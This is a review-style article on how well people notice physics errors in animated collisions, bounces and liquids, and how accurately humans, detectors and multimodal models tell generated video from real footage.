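Where people look has a large effect on whether they notice errors in collisions. In one experiment in O'Sullivan and Dingliana's *Collisions and Perception*, published two years before the threshold study, 20 people kept their eyes on a red sphere in the middle of the screen while two green spheres approached each other nearby and moved apart again. The green spheres either touched or left a gap of 4 or 8 mm. People detected fewer gaps the further the collision was from the red sphere, and detection fell faster for the smaller gap. The greatest distance was only 7.2 degrees of visual angle, or about 9 cm on a screen 70 cm away. Someone watching a person's face in a clip could easily be looking further than that from a collision at the person's hands.

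Other moving objects also make a bad collision harder to notice if they look like the colliding ones. Twelve people watched two white discs approach each other and separate, sometimes without touching, while one, five or nine other circles moved around the screen. Red circles made no reliable difference. White circles identical to the discs made gaps between the discs harder to detect, especially when there were more circles, although the effect was statistically reliable only for the larger of the two gaps. In this experiment and the one with green spheres, people had to answer "touched" if they were unsure, so some misses may reflect the instruction rather than a failure to see the gap.

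Rotation can hide errors in a different way. O'Sullivan and Dingliana had 20 people rate how believable it looked when two L-shaped objects collided. The crudest simulation treated each object as a sphere and so gave it almost no spin, which looked obviously wrong. When the researchers added random spin to this simulation, viewers rated its collisions about as believable as more accurate ones. Almost everyone said the collisions looked most realistic when the objects spun a lot. When the objects moved fast, viewers rated the accurate collisions as less believable than those with random spin. One viewer admitted that they couldn't judge the fast collisions and rated them badly for that reason.

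O'Sullivan and Dingliana explain this with earlier work by Dennis Proffitt and David Gilden, who found that people judge moving objects by one kind of information at a time. That works for a ball that only changes speed, but not for an object that moves and rotates at the same time. In *Understanding collision dynamics* (1989), Gilden and Proffitt found that people used similar shortcuts to judge which of two colliding objects was heavier. People assumed that an object that bounced backwards was lighter than the one it hit, and that the faster object was lighter.

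These two rules can contradict each other. Suppose an object of mass $m_A$ moving at speed $v$ hits a resting object of mass $m_B$ head-on, and no energy is lost. Their velocities afterwards are:

$$v_A=\frac{m_A-m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v \qquad v_B=\frac{2m_A}{m_A+m_B}\,v$$

If the second object is twice as heavy, the first bounces back at a third of its original speed and the second moves off at two thirds of that speed. The first object's backward bounce correctly suggests that it is lighter, but its lower speed suggests that it is heavier. Someone who relies on whichever feature stands out cannot reliably tell whether the whole collision is possible.

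### When one object seems to push another

Psychologists have also studied whether a collision looks as if it caused the motion that followed. Albert Michotte showed people one shape moving up to another and stopping, and the second shape immediately moving off. People had a strong impression that the first shape had launched the second, but the impression disappeared if there was a long enough pause at contact. Twardy and Bingham (2002) criticise Michotte's reliance on subjective measures and point out that later research on perceived causality has not shown which physical properties people perceive.

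A collision can look causal without being correct, and a viewer can notice an error without concluding that it is impossible. In O'Sullivan and Dingliana's experiments, viewers found spheres that paused for 100 or 300 milliseconds before separating less believable than spheres that did not. But they complained that the spheres seemed to "stick together" or were "less bouncy", describing the pause as a property of the material. A person checking a generated clip could do the same and approve a faulty collision because they think the balls are soft.

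In *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism*, Meding, Bruijns and colleagues (2020) tested how realistic images affect the impression that one object makes another move. Nine people saw a collision between flat discs, a similar collision between lifelike billiard balls, and a third version in which the billiard balls also moved correctly after contact, with the first rebounding slightly and the second sliding briefly before it rolled. The researchers added pauses of up to 400 milliseconds and asked people to rate from 1 to 9 how probable it was that an event immediately before had caused the second object to move.

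The lifelike balls with simplified motion received the lowest ratings, below even the flat discs. The lifelike balls with correct motion received the highest, about 1.8 points above those with simplified motion. Correct motion with a noticeable pause of 100 milliseconds looked as causal as simplified motion with no pause. Meding and colleagues suggest that realistic images lead people to expect realistic motion.

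If so, lifelike generated clips with bad physics should look wrong to people checking them. But the researchers themselves did not at first feel that anything was missing from the simplified billiard collision, and noticed how weak it looked only when they compared it with the correct one. They also found the correct version somewhat unrealistic at first. Someone checking a single generated clip has no correct version to compare it with.

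### When a ball seems alive

An object that gains energy in a collision can look as if it is moving under its own power. According to Vicovaro and colleagues, this happens in displays like Michotte's when the second object leaves more than twice as fast as the first arrived, although people still think the contact set it off. Twice the speed is also the physical limit for a head-on collision with an object at rest. In the equation for $v_B$, the speed approaches $2v$ as the struck object becomes very light, but never exceeds it. Kominsky et al. (2017) propose that a physical regularity and a constraint on perception together lead viewers to see collisions in distinct categories.

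The bouncing experiment by Vicovaro and colleagues showed a similar change. They varied gravity and the coefficient of restitution $C$, which is the speed just after the bounce divided by the speed just before. A real ball dropped onto a hard floor always has a $C$ below 1 because it loses some energy. The animations had values from 0.25 to 1.75, and at 1.75 the disc rises to about three times the height it fell from.

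When the disc bounced three times, most viewers classified an animation as a physical bounce only if $C$ was 1 or less, and as the movement of a living thing only if $C$ was above 1. The most common answer changed between 0.875 and 1.125, close to the physical limit of 1. In an earlier experiment by Twardy and Bingham, which the Padova group reviews, a ball that bounced several times also looked unnatural when $C$ was above 1 and most natural at 0.9.

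Viewers did much worse with only one bounce. Under the weakest gravity, most of them accepted even a $C$ of 1.75 as a physical bounce, as long as the disc sped up on the way down and slowed on the way up. More bounces help partly because the error accumulates. With a $C$ of 1.125, the disc rises 27% above its starting height after one bounce, but to about twice its starting height after three. Viewers may therefore miss an error in a generated clip that ends after the first bounce, even if the error would be obvious had the clip run a second longer.

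An object that seems alive is a useful clue to a physical error, but only if the object is plainly inanimate. A ball that gains height as it bounces is suspicious, but a frog can do the same by jumping. Viewers who notice the extra energy still need to recognise the object to know that it is a violation.

### Realistic and crowded scenes

Later work suggests that people may be more forgiving of errors in realistic scenes than with plain spheres. *Can We Distinguish Biological Motions of Virtual Humans?* (Hoyet, Multon and colleagues, 2010) cites a 2009 study by Reitsma and O'Sullivan in which viewers tolerated significantly larger errors of certain types in realistic scenarios. The effect was specific to a snooker scene, so realistic images alone probably did not cause it. Snooker players put spin on the ball, and viewers who know this may accept an odd path as a trick shot. This does not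 contradict the results with billiard balls, because Meding and colleagues asked viewers about cause and did not ask them to find errors.

Errors are even harder to see in crowded scenes. Yeh and colleagues simulated cannonballs and two cars smashing into brick walls around ten human figures, and added random errors of up to 0.1% to the program's calculations. The largest resulting speed error was about 30 times the threshold for two spheres, but the scene still looked believable to the researchers. Many of the large errors lasted only a frame or two and affected bricks that were barely moving, where a tiny change in speed is a huge percentage. The researchers call their visual check "highly subjective", and they did not test the scene on independent viewers. Their result shows that the sphere thresholds cannot simply be applied to a collapsing wall, but it does not establish a threshold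 for the wall.

The people in the sphere experiments had several advantages over someone checking a generated clip. They knew a collision was coming, where on the screen it would happen and that it might be distorted, and they saw it repeatedly with nothing else to watch. O'Sullivan and Dingliana wanted to move on to tasks that did not direct people's attention to the collisions. Without these advantages, people would probably miss more errors than the acceptance curve predicts, including more than 72% of one-frame pauses. An ordinary scene would give them some extra help, though, because shadows and reflections are strong clues to whether two objects are touching, and a sphere on a black background has neither.

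## How well people see errors in liquids

A viewer judging the motion of a liquid has to check several things at once, because every part of the liquid can move differently. Most of those things depend partly on properties that a camera does not record. Simpler events give the viewer less to check, since a ball in flight has one path and a collision has one moment of contact.

### What a viewer could check

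Physicists describe flowing liquids with the Navier–Stokes equations, which Um, Hu and Thuerey (2017), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods*, write as

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t}+\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{g}-\frac{\nabla P}{\rho}+\nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u},\qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u}=0$$

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of liquid with velocity $\mathbf{u}$. The right side lists the causes: gravity $\mathbf{g}$, differences in pressure $P$ (divided by the density $\rho$), and internal friction, which grows with the liquid's viscosity $\nu$, or thickness. The second equation means that as much liquid flows into any small region as flows out, so the total volume stays the same.

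A video shows velocity only where something visible moves, usually at the surface. Viewers have to infer or assume the pressure, density and viscosity.

| Property | What the image can show | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Liquid levels in the containers | Depth and shape of the containers, liquid out of frame |
| Displacement | How far the level rises when an object goes in | Whether the object is hollow or absorbs liquid |
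| Level surface | Tilt of a still liquid against the horizon | Tilt of the camera, acceleration of the container |
| Flow around obstacles | Liquid passing through a solid wall | Gaps and slopes behind the obstacle |
| Viscosity | How fast the liquid spreads and whether it clumps | What the liquid is |
| Splash | Height and number of drops | Speed of impact, surface tension |
| Settling time | How long the surface keeps moving | Viscosity, size of the container |

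Water running through the side of a glass is a gross violation that no hidden property could explain. Most other errors in the table are matters of degree, and viewers can often find an explanation for them.

### The surface of a tilted glass

The surface of still water stays level however far its glass is tilted. An error here can be measured as a single angle, which makes it the easiest liquid error to test.

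Many people get the angle wrong when they draw the water surface in a tilted glass. In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) gave this task to 120 adults in Munich, with the glass tilted by 50°, and only 63 drew a line within 5° of horizontal. Waitresses and bartenders did worse than the other groups, but Tenney et al. (2026) repeated the experiment with 407 adults in Germany and found no significant effect of experience.

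People who watch a liquid instead of drawing it make similar errors, unless they know that a liquid's surface stays level. *Augmented Reality Water-Level Task* (Abadi, 2023) describes a 1978 experiment by Howard, who showed people three-dimensional image sequences of a container of cola as it tilted by 45°. Howard had rotated the camera and the background to put the liquid at a false angle. Viewers who knew the rule identified every false sequence. Those who did not accepted surfaces that leaned up to 10° in the same direction as the container, or up to 20° in the opposite direction. Howard then told 12 people the rule, and eight of them identified every false sequence.

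Knowing that a still liquid's surface stays level helps only if people think to apply that rule. McAfee and Proffitt (1991), in *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids*, found that people who had drawn the surface wrongly did much better when the task led them to judge it against the surroundings instead of the container. They concluded that people fail because they are solving a different problem, not because they don't know the rule.

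In Abadi's own experiment, nobody mentioned the rule to the 35 students, who wore an augmented-reality headset, handled pairs of half-full virtual containers and chose the one whose water looked more natural. When one surface was correct, the other's maximum tilt ranged from 14° to 45° across trials. The students chose the correct one 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and all of them said that the difference was not immediately noticeable. Hiding each container while they moved it did not change the results, so seeing the water slosh did not help them.

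That figure does not describe a typical viewer, because Abadi recruited students who scored very high or very low on a drawing test. The error also disappeared whenever a container stood upright or lay flat, so it may have been hard to see in some trials. Even so, someone who checks a generated clip without thinking about the rule could easily miss a surface that tilts by 10°.

### Seeing how thick a liquid is

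People are much better at judging viscosity. In *Visual Features in the Perception of Liquids* (van Assen, Barla and Fleming, 2018), 12 people watched simulated liquids pour onto an object and rated how thick they looked. The 32 liquids ranged from water to molten glass. True viscosity accounted for 96% of the variation in the average ratings. It still accounted for 92% when people rated seven viscosities across eight very different scenes, such as liquid oozing through holes or turning a waterwheel.

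To find out what people were looking at, the researchers had other groups rate the same clips for 20 features of shape and motion, without mentioning viscosity. Those ratings reduced to four factors: how far the liquid spread out, how irregular it was, how straight and angular it looked, and how it moved. A formula fitted only to the pouring clips accounted for 88% of the variation in viscosity ratings in the eight other scenes. An earlier model by Kawabe and colleagues, which uses only motion in the flat image, accounted for 23%. Van Assen and colleagues take this as a sign that viewers also use the liquid's three-dimensional shape.

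Colour and transparency seem to have little effect on how people judge the viscosity of artificial liquids. *Both optical and rheological properties contribute to viscosity judgements* cites an experiment in which these liquids were as different as milk and water, yet viscosity accounted for more than 99% of the variation in judgements. Appearance did contribute when people could see and touch real liquids.

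Every liquid in van Assen's clips was physically possible, so people's skill at judging viscosity in them doesn't show that they can find errors. Viewers can tell that a viscosity is wrong only if they know what the liquid is meant to be, as when milk pours like honey. None of these experiments measured how thick milk must look before people object.

### Predicting where a liquid will go

A viewer might also notice an error because the liquid ends up somewhere unexpected. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) tested how accurate such expectations are. Sixty-five people saw still pictures of a liquid above a set of obstacles and predicted how much would flow into each of two basins. One group made predictions for water and the other for honey. Their average predictions correlated with the simulated outcomes at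 0.76 for water and 0.73 for honey, where 1 is a perfect match.

In a harder version, 21 people predicted how much liquid would land in a cup, using scenes chosen so that water and honey would behave very differently. The correlation was 0.69 for honey and 0.41 for water. These figures are based on averages across people, which tend to cancel out individual mistakes, so a single checker would probably do worse.

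Bates and colleagues propose that people run a rough mental simulation of the liquid as a collection of particles. At each step, their computer version calculates pressure from how crowded each particle is, then uses pressure, friction and gravity to update the particle's speed and position. It matched people's answers well with just 50 particles, whereas computer graphics might use millions. The match improved when the researchers slowed the particles down, so that the liquid fell and splashed less energetically than it should. This slow, coarse simulation correlated with the first group's water predictions at 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the correct outcomes, so people's mistakes resembled those of the simulation.

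If people imagine liquids this way, they should know roughly where most of the liquid will go but have little idea where individual drops will land. They may also confuse a slow liquid with a thick one. Bates and colleagues could explain people's predictions about honey equally well by simulating a thick, sticky liquid or by simulating water with extra slowing. If a video generator made water fall too slowly, some viewers might see a thicker liquid, much as viewers of the delayed collisions thought the spheres were sticky.

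Pouring may be easier to predict. Bates and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Kubricht and colleagues asked people how far a container of liquid can tilt before it spills. They report that particle simulations matched people's answers very accurately. That task requires looking only one step ahead. *Consistent Probabilistic Simulation Underlying Human Judgment in Substance Dynamics* (2017), also by Kubricht and colleagues, again used obstacles and basins and compared liquid, sand and solid balls.

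In the basin experiments, people made predictions from a still picture. Someone checking a generated video also sees the outcome, and might reject it because it looks wrong or accept it because it seems reasonable in hindsight. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

### Telling an accurate simulation from a rough one

Um and colleagues came closer to the checker's task by asking people to compare moving liquids. They collected 48,800 choices from 557 people online. In the main scene, a block of water collapsed inside a three-metre tank and hit an obstacle. People saw two simulations of this event next to a video of the real experiment and chose the simulation that looked more like the video.

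The researchers converted the choices into a score $s$ for each simulation, using the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a viewer chooses simulation $i$ over simulation $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_i-s_j}}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}}$$

so equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 2 points means that $i$ wins about 88% of the time.

Um and colleagues compared six simulations with transparent water, three from each of two programs. When viewers could see the real video for reference, the scores imply that people would choose the best simulation over the worst 99.5% of the time. When other viewers were asked which simulation they preferred without seeing the video, the one that had scored best came last, and people would choose it over the one that had scored worst only 16% of the time.

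Without the real video in view, more detail did not help either. One of the programs ran at several resolutions, and its finest version had 64 times as many particles as its coarsest. The finest version would beat the coarsest 98% of the time with the real video in view, but only 47% of the time without it.

The question changed along with the display, and people may prefer a splash that they know to be less realistic, so the results do not establish that people cannot recognise accurate water without a reference. The water's appearance also mattered. When it was opaque, which made its surface easy to see, people would prefer the finest version over the coarsest 84% of the time even without the reference video.

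A reference video can help even if it shows a different scene. Using a video of waves at a seashore as the reference produced nearly the same ranking as using the video of the tank (a correlation of 0.93). A video of water sloshing in a much smaller tank did not reliably reproduce that ranking. Someone checking a generated clip might therefore do better by comparing it with real footage of a similar flow.

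Splashes strongly influenced these judgements. When Um and colleagues used a neural network to add splashes to one simulation of the collapsing water, people chose the new version over the original 87% of the time. Spray may contain only a small part of the water, so adding it can make a clip look much more realistic without improving how the bulk of the liquid behaves.

### Why liquids have no single threshold

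An experimenter can describe the error in a falling ball's gravity with one number and increase it until viewers notice. A single number can't adequately describe the error in a liquid, which has too many moving parts. The finest simulation of the collapsing water tracked 5.3 million particles, and each could move incorrectly in a different way. Two clips could have the same total error, spread too thinly through the spray to see in one and concentrated in a jet that shoots upwards in the other.

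A splash also has no single correct outcome. If someone pours the same glass twice, the drops land in different places, because tiny differences at the start grow as the liquid splashes. Viewers can therefore judge only whether a splash looks plausible. A video generator can meet that standard by reproducing the usual look of ripples, foam and drops, even if the amount of liquid slowly changes. Diffusion training does not prevent this, because its loss function has no term for volume.

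Researchers could still measure a threshold for one property in one scene, and Howard nearly did so for a level surface by using false angles. None of the experiments described here measured a threshold for volume, displacement, splash height or settling time.

### A glass that gains 15%

Suppose that someone in a generated clip pours 200 ml of water from a jug into a straight-sided glass, and that the glass ends up holding 230 ml. If the glass is 6 cm across on the inside, the height of the water is

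$$h=\frac{V}{\pi r^2}=\frac{200}{\pi\times 3^2}\approx 7.1\text{ cm}$$

With 230 ml, the water is 8.1 cm high. A difference of one centimetre is easy to see if two glasses stand side by side, but the clip shows only one, so to find the error the viewer has to work out how much water left the jug. If the jug is 12 cm across, its level drops by 1.8 cm instead of the 2.0 cm needed to supply 230 ml. The viewer therefore has to notice a discrepancy of less than 3 mm, probably while someone is holding the jug at an angle.

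The shape of the glass can make the error even harder to see. In a cone-shaped glass, volume grows with the cube of the height, so 15% more water raises the level by only 4.8%, from 7.0 to 7.3 cm. The glass could also grow by 4.8% in every direction during the clip, which would add 15% to the volume without changing how full it looked. If the jug is opaque or out of frame, nothing in the image contradicts the 230 ml, so even a perfect viewer could not identify a violation.

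None of these experiments varied the total volume, so they do not show whether people would notice the extra 30 ml. Bates and colleagues asked what share of a fixed amount of liquid would go each way, and Abadi's containers always stayed exactly half full. Um and colleagues include constant volume in their equations but did not test errors in volume. Hecht and Proffitt asked people to draw the level water would reach when poured from one glass into another of a different width, but only to distract them from the tilted glass, and they left those answers out of their results.

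If people mentally simulate a liquid as 50 particles, they might notice a 15% gain in liquid, because even a coarse simulation could register seven or eight extra particles. But they would have to keep track of the total while they watched, and no one in these experiments had to do that. The scores that annotators give to fluids in generated clips cannot be used to find the smallest error people can notice, because the true size of the error in those clips is unknown.

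## How well viewers tell generated video from real footage

The experiments on falls, collisions and liquids used animations with errors the researchers had chosen. Most studies of generated video instead ask viewers whether a model made the clip, and researchers can always score the answer. This work began with deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has swapped or altered someone's face. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of how well people detect them. In an early experiment, reported in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), paid participants judged 66% of clips correctly on their own and 73% after seeing a leading detection model's prediction. But they did worse when the model was wrong. After they saw that it gave a video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance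 of being fake, the share who correctly called the video a deepfake fell from 56% to 34%. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, the share fell from 70% to 55%.

### Where people look

People's ability to spot deepfakes depends partly on how well they perceive faces. When Groh and colleagues turned the videos upside down, which makes faces harder to read, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Face perception doesn't help viewers judge a falling ball, so Shi and colleagues' tests of physical scenes without faces are relevant here.

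The study used 20 real clips from Physics-IQ, a dataset of filmed physical events, and 20 from the stock library Adobe Stock that showed nature, wildlife, food and sport. Google's Veo 3.1 generated a counterpart to each from a written description and a frame of the real clip. All clips lasted five seconds. Forty adults watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence. After a break, they watched another 20, said which they thought were AI-generated and explained why. Nobody saw both versions of a scene, and an eye tracker recorded where each person looked.

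In the second task, people were right 66.4% of the time, and 36 of the 40 scored above 50%. They scored 70.8% on the Physics-IQ scenes and 62.0% on the stock scenes. Viewers may find it easier to tell generated video from real footage when the physics is visible, but the gap could easily be chance because scores varied widely (a standard deviation of about 24 points in each set). The stock footage is also professionally edited, which may make it look more like generated video.

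People's eye movements were almost the same for real and generated clips, but differed depending on which kind they thought they were watching. People who took a generated clip for real made more fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot, than people who recognised it as generated. Shi and colleagues think that these viewers kept scanning for a fault, found none and settled on "real". Groh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in response times, with accuracy falling by about one percentage point for each extra ten seconds people took to answer. Long inspection is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked a clip well, since it may only mean that the clip is hard to judge.

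In one generated clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball turns from green to brown. People who thought the clip was real had looked mostly at parts of the picture other than the tennis ball. This fits the idea that viewers miss gross violations of physics, such as this colour change, because they are looking elsewhere. But it is only one example, and noticing the change may instead have affected where people looked, since anyone who sees a ball changing colour will probably keep looking at it.

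The task also changed where people looked. In another generated clip, a burning stick bursts a balloon while one stick on a rotating apparatus becomes two. When people only had to describe the clip, they watched the burst and then the scraps on the table. When they were looking for signs of AI, they spread their gaze more widely and spent more of it on the apparatus. Across the generated clips, people looking for signs of AI made longer eye movements and shorter fixations. Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of this. Still, an engineer checking whether a simulated robot picks up the cup is watching for content, and is likely to miss faults away from the gripper.

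### Putting the studies on one scale

An accuracy of 66.4% combines two kinds of error, calling generated clips real and calling real clips generated, without showing how often each occurred. Studies can be compared using Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In this section, a hit means calling a generated clip generated, whether or not its physics is wrong.

Shi and colleagues give their errors as shares of all judgements: 18.1% were generated clips that people called real, and 15.5% were real clips that people called generated. Half of the judgements concerned generated clips, so each share has to be doubled to get a rate. People missed 36.2% of the generated clips, which leaves a hit rate of 63.8%, and they raised false alarms on 31.0% of the real ones:

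$$J = 0.638 - 0.310 \approx 0.33$$

A figure caption in the paper reverses the two kinds of error. Swapping them gives 0.690 − 0.362, so J is unchanged.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI, graphics or video. Viewers could replay each clip as often as they liked. Eighteen clips were real. Of the other 18, Veo 3 made six from text alone, LTX Video made six by animating a still image, and Wan VACE made six by extending a real video beyond the edges of its frame. People correctly identified 79% of the animated stills, 49% of the extended videos and 43% of the text-to-video clips as generated, for an average of 57%. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for generated ones, so J is 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21. For the text-to-video clips alone, J is 0.07, which is barely better than guessing.

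Each method used a different model, so the results cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The designers who made the clips also kept only the best of several attempts, which probably removed the most obvious faults.

A hit rate can mislead when viewers also call many real clips generated. People recognised 61% of the extended videos of natural scenery as generated, and Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that the method is easier to spot in such scenes. But people also called about 52% of the real nature clips generated, so J, the difference between the two rates, is only about 0.09. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but their totals suggest a slight bias the other way, because people called 46.5% of the clips generated when half of them were.

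Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, worked with far more clips. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and nine generators used the first frames to produce about 16,000 fakes. Twenty reviewers labelled the clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated", with three reviewers for each clip. They chose "generated" in 60.3% of judgements on generated clips and 22.8% of judgements on real ones:

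$$J = 0.603 - 0.228 \approx 0.38$$

This treats "uncertain" as a failure to flag the clip. Treating it as a flag also gives 0.38.

The average combines very different results for different generators. Reviewers recognised 75.8% of clips from OmniWeaving, an open-source generator, as generated, but only 40.7% of those from the commercial Seedance 2.0. Using the same false-alarm rate for both, J is 0.53 for OmniWeaving and 0.18 for Seedance 2.0. A study's J therefore depends heavily on which generators it includes, and it will go out of date as generators improve.

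Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults on everyday scenes, such as cooking and melting glaciers. Each person watched 18 silent clips, nine real and nine generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly identified 61.5% of the generated clips and 63.5% of the real ones, so J is 0.615 − 0.365 = 0.25.

| Study | Generated clips called generated | Real clips called generated | J |
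|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.21 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.25 |
| Shi and colleagues | 63.8% | 31.0% | 0.33 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 22.8% | 0.38 |

The hit rates are all close to 60%, so most of the difference in J comes from how often people mistook real footage for generated video. The crisis reviewers made this mistake least often, perhaps partly because they could answer "uncertain", although they chose that for only about 5% of the real clips.

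Liang and colleagues also found that some clips fool nearly everyone. All three reviewers called 1,080 of the generated clips real. When two more reviewers judged those clips, both called 633 of them (59%) real. Individual reviewers called generated clips real in 33.9% of judgements, so if every clip had been equally convincing, both new reviewers would have called only about 11% of these clips real. Even at the rate for Seedance 2.0, the figure would have been 27%. Adding reviewers will therefore catch fewer of the remaining fakes than the average hit rate suggests.

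### Close-ups with sound

People did much better in *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). ASMR videos are close-ups of actions such as cutting, tapping and brushing, with crisp sounds that many viewers find soothing. Ten annotators judged equal numbers of real and generated clips, with sound where there was any. Their average accuracy across seven generators was 89.1%. Because half of the clips were generated, J is twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.78. It is 0.63 for clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, which were the hardest to tell from real ones.

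This score may be high because some of the annotators did research on video generation, the sound often failed to match the action, and close-ups give viewers little else to look at. Obvious faults may also have helped. In one Sora 2 clip, a tomato keeps its shape after someone slices it, and in another, a knife cuts into the hand holding the fruit. However, the score is less reliable than the others because the paper's F1 scores for people, which combine hits and false alarms differently, are inconsistent with its accuracy figures.

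The multimodal models did worse than people. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had an accuracy of 76.3% and a J of 0.53, while GPT-5 reached 67.1% and 0.34. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had less information than people did, because Wang and colleagues gave them eight still frames from each clip, and a half-second fall could happen entirely between two frames.

Even these scores overstate how well the models can tell generated video from real footage. Sora 2 adds a visible watermark to its clips, and several models relied on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 96% of the Sora 2 clips as generated with the watermark and 25% without it. Most models also leaned strongly towards answering "real". GPT-4o, for example, flagged only 5% of the Veo 3.1 Fast clips. Adding sound raised accuracy by about five points on clips from Veo and Sora, partly because Sora 2 often produced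 human speech instead of the sound an object should have made.

There is only weak evidence that models judge clips from their own company's generators more leniently. Wang and colleagues suspect that they do, citing the low scores of Gemini models on clips from Google's Veo. But Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on Veo clips than on clips from three of the other generators, and people also found Veo clips the hardest to tell from real footage, so the clips may just be more convincing.

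### Confidence and suspicion

Viewers' confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, so an overseer may not be able to rely on the people who are surest of their answers. The least accurate quarter of participants got 45% of the clips right but were 62% certain on average, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% certain. Participants also ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high.

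Part of the gap between the two quarters is luck, because each person judged only 18 clips. If everyone had a true accuracy of 62.5%, scores would still vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625\times0.375}{18}}\approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky as well as overconfident, and would probably score higher on another 18 clips. The result still gives little reason to trust a checker for being confident. Confidence may be more useful for comparing answers than for comparing people: Groh and colleagues found that answers given with medium or high confidence were much more accurate than those given with low confidence.

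How viewers are questioned also affects their answers. *Looks real, feels fake* reports an experiment in which 128 Americans watched real and deepfake interviews with famous actors. Compared with more indirect questions, asking directly whether a clip was a deepfake made them better at recognising the fakes but worse at recognising the authentic clips. People show this pattern when they lower their response criterion, the amount of oddness they need before they flag a clip. Viewers can also become suspicious without being prompted. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said that someone had digitally altered it.

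Viewers can become more suspicious during a session. Groh and colleagues found that with every additional video, their paid participants became 0.9% more likely to call any video a deepfake. By the end of about 20 videos, they were roughly 18% better at identifying deepfakes and 18% worse at identifying real videos, with no change in overall accuracy. Someone reviewing a long queue of clips could become more suspicious in the same way and appear to be getting better at finding faults. The rise in false alarms would show up only if the queue included clips known to have no faults.

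Attempts to improve detection have had modest results. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of still images in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* and found that people were 62.2% accurate in experiments designed to help them, considerably higher than in the other experiments. They advise caution about the practical value of this result.

### Combining people and detectors

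Participants who saw the detection model's verdict became more accurate on average, but only because the model was usually right. Their accuracy scores rose by 10.4% on the 40 clips that the model classified correctly and fell by 2.7% on the 10 where it was wrong or undecided. They changed their confidence in only 24% of trials, so they did not simply copy the model, but they had no good way to tell which verdicts to ignore.

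An alternative is to collect human and AI judgements separately and have a program combine them. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested this with 200 people and 95 detectors. The clips were face swaps, some based on YouTube footage and others on volunteers' phone recordings made at home. Individual people were right 74% of the time on the YouTube clips and 78% on the home recordings, compared with 61% and 54% for individual detectors. People's errors were mostly missed fakes, while the detectors' were mostly real clips flagged as fake.

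About six people judged each clip. An average of their answers, giving more weight to people who did well on other clips, was right on 89% of the YouTube clips and 93% of the home recordings. Giving the detectors half the weight raised accuracy to 94% on the YouTube clips but not on the home recordings, where it was 92%, because the detectors' accuracy on those was close to chance.

The clearest benefit was fewer confident errors, which Postiglione and colleagues define as answers more than 0.7 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual people made such errors in 19% and 17% of judgements on the two sets. The groups of people did so in 2% and 1%, and the combination of people and detectors never did. Some of this improvement is automatic, because an average is rarely extreme. But the people and the detectors also made different mistakes, since no clip produced a confident error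 from both groups.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also argues for combining independent judgements, partly using data that Groh and colleagues collected. For the Kim Jong-un deepfake, the model put the chance that the video was fake at 2%. If people never see that estimate, it cannot lead them to abandon a correct answer, though it still lowers the average.

Combining human and model votes only works well if people and models fail on different clips, which is less certain for fully generated video. Liang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 633 clips that had fooled all five reviewers, each paired with its real counterpart. Its J was 0.09, compared with 0.22 on an ordinary selection of clips from the same generators. The clips that fooled people were also harder for the model, so adding its vote would help least on those clips.

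### How much of this is about physics

Viewers in these studies often answer correctly for reasons unrelated to physics. Shi and colleagues asked their 40 participants how they had decided, and classed 25 as looking for specific anomalies, such as things that "defy" a law of nature. The other 15 relied on a general impression, such as artificial-looking textures or a scene in which "everything looks too perfect", even though the study used physical scenes, where physics should have mattered most.

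Studies of faces and speech point to other clues. The questionnaire in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) lists seven kinds of visual cue that might have helped someone decide whether a video was fake: faces, bodies, objects, backgrounds, image quality, editing, and colour and lighting. The objects category includes odd shapes, reflections and overlaps, but not how objects move. People can also use what they already know. Groh and colleagues suggest that viewers of the political deepfakes may have considered whether Putin or Kim speaks English.

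Some evidence suggests that motion helps viewers. In *Is this real?*, people performed at chance with still images of faces but did better than an algorithm with videos. The researchers link the video result to cues such as movement and consistency over time. However, the stills and videos came from separate studies, and noticing that a mouth moves wrongly is a different skill from noticing that a ball falls too slowly.

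These studies also count a miss when a generated clip has correct physics and a viewer calls it real. This is especially likely with quiet scenes, such as a landscape where very little moves.

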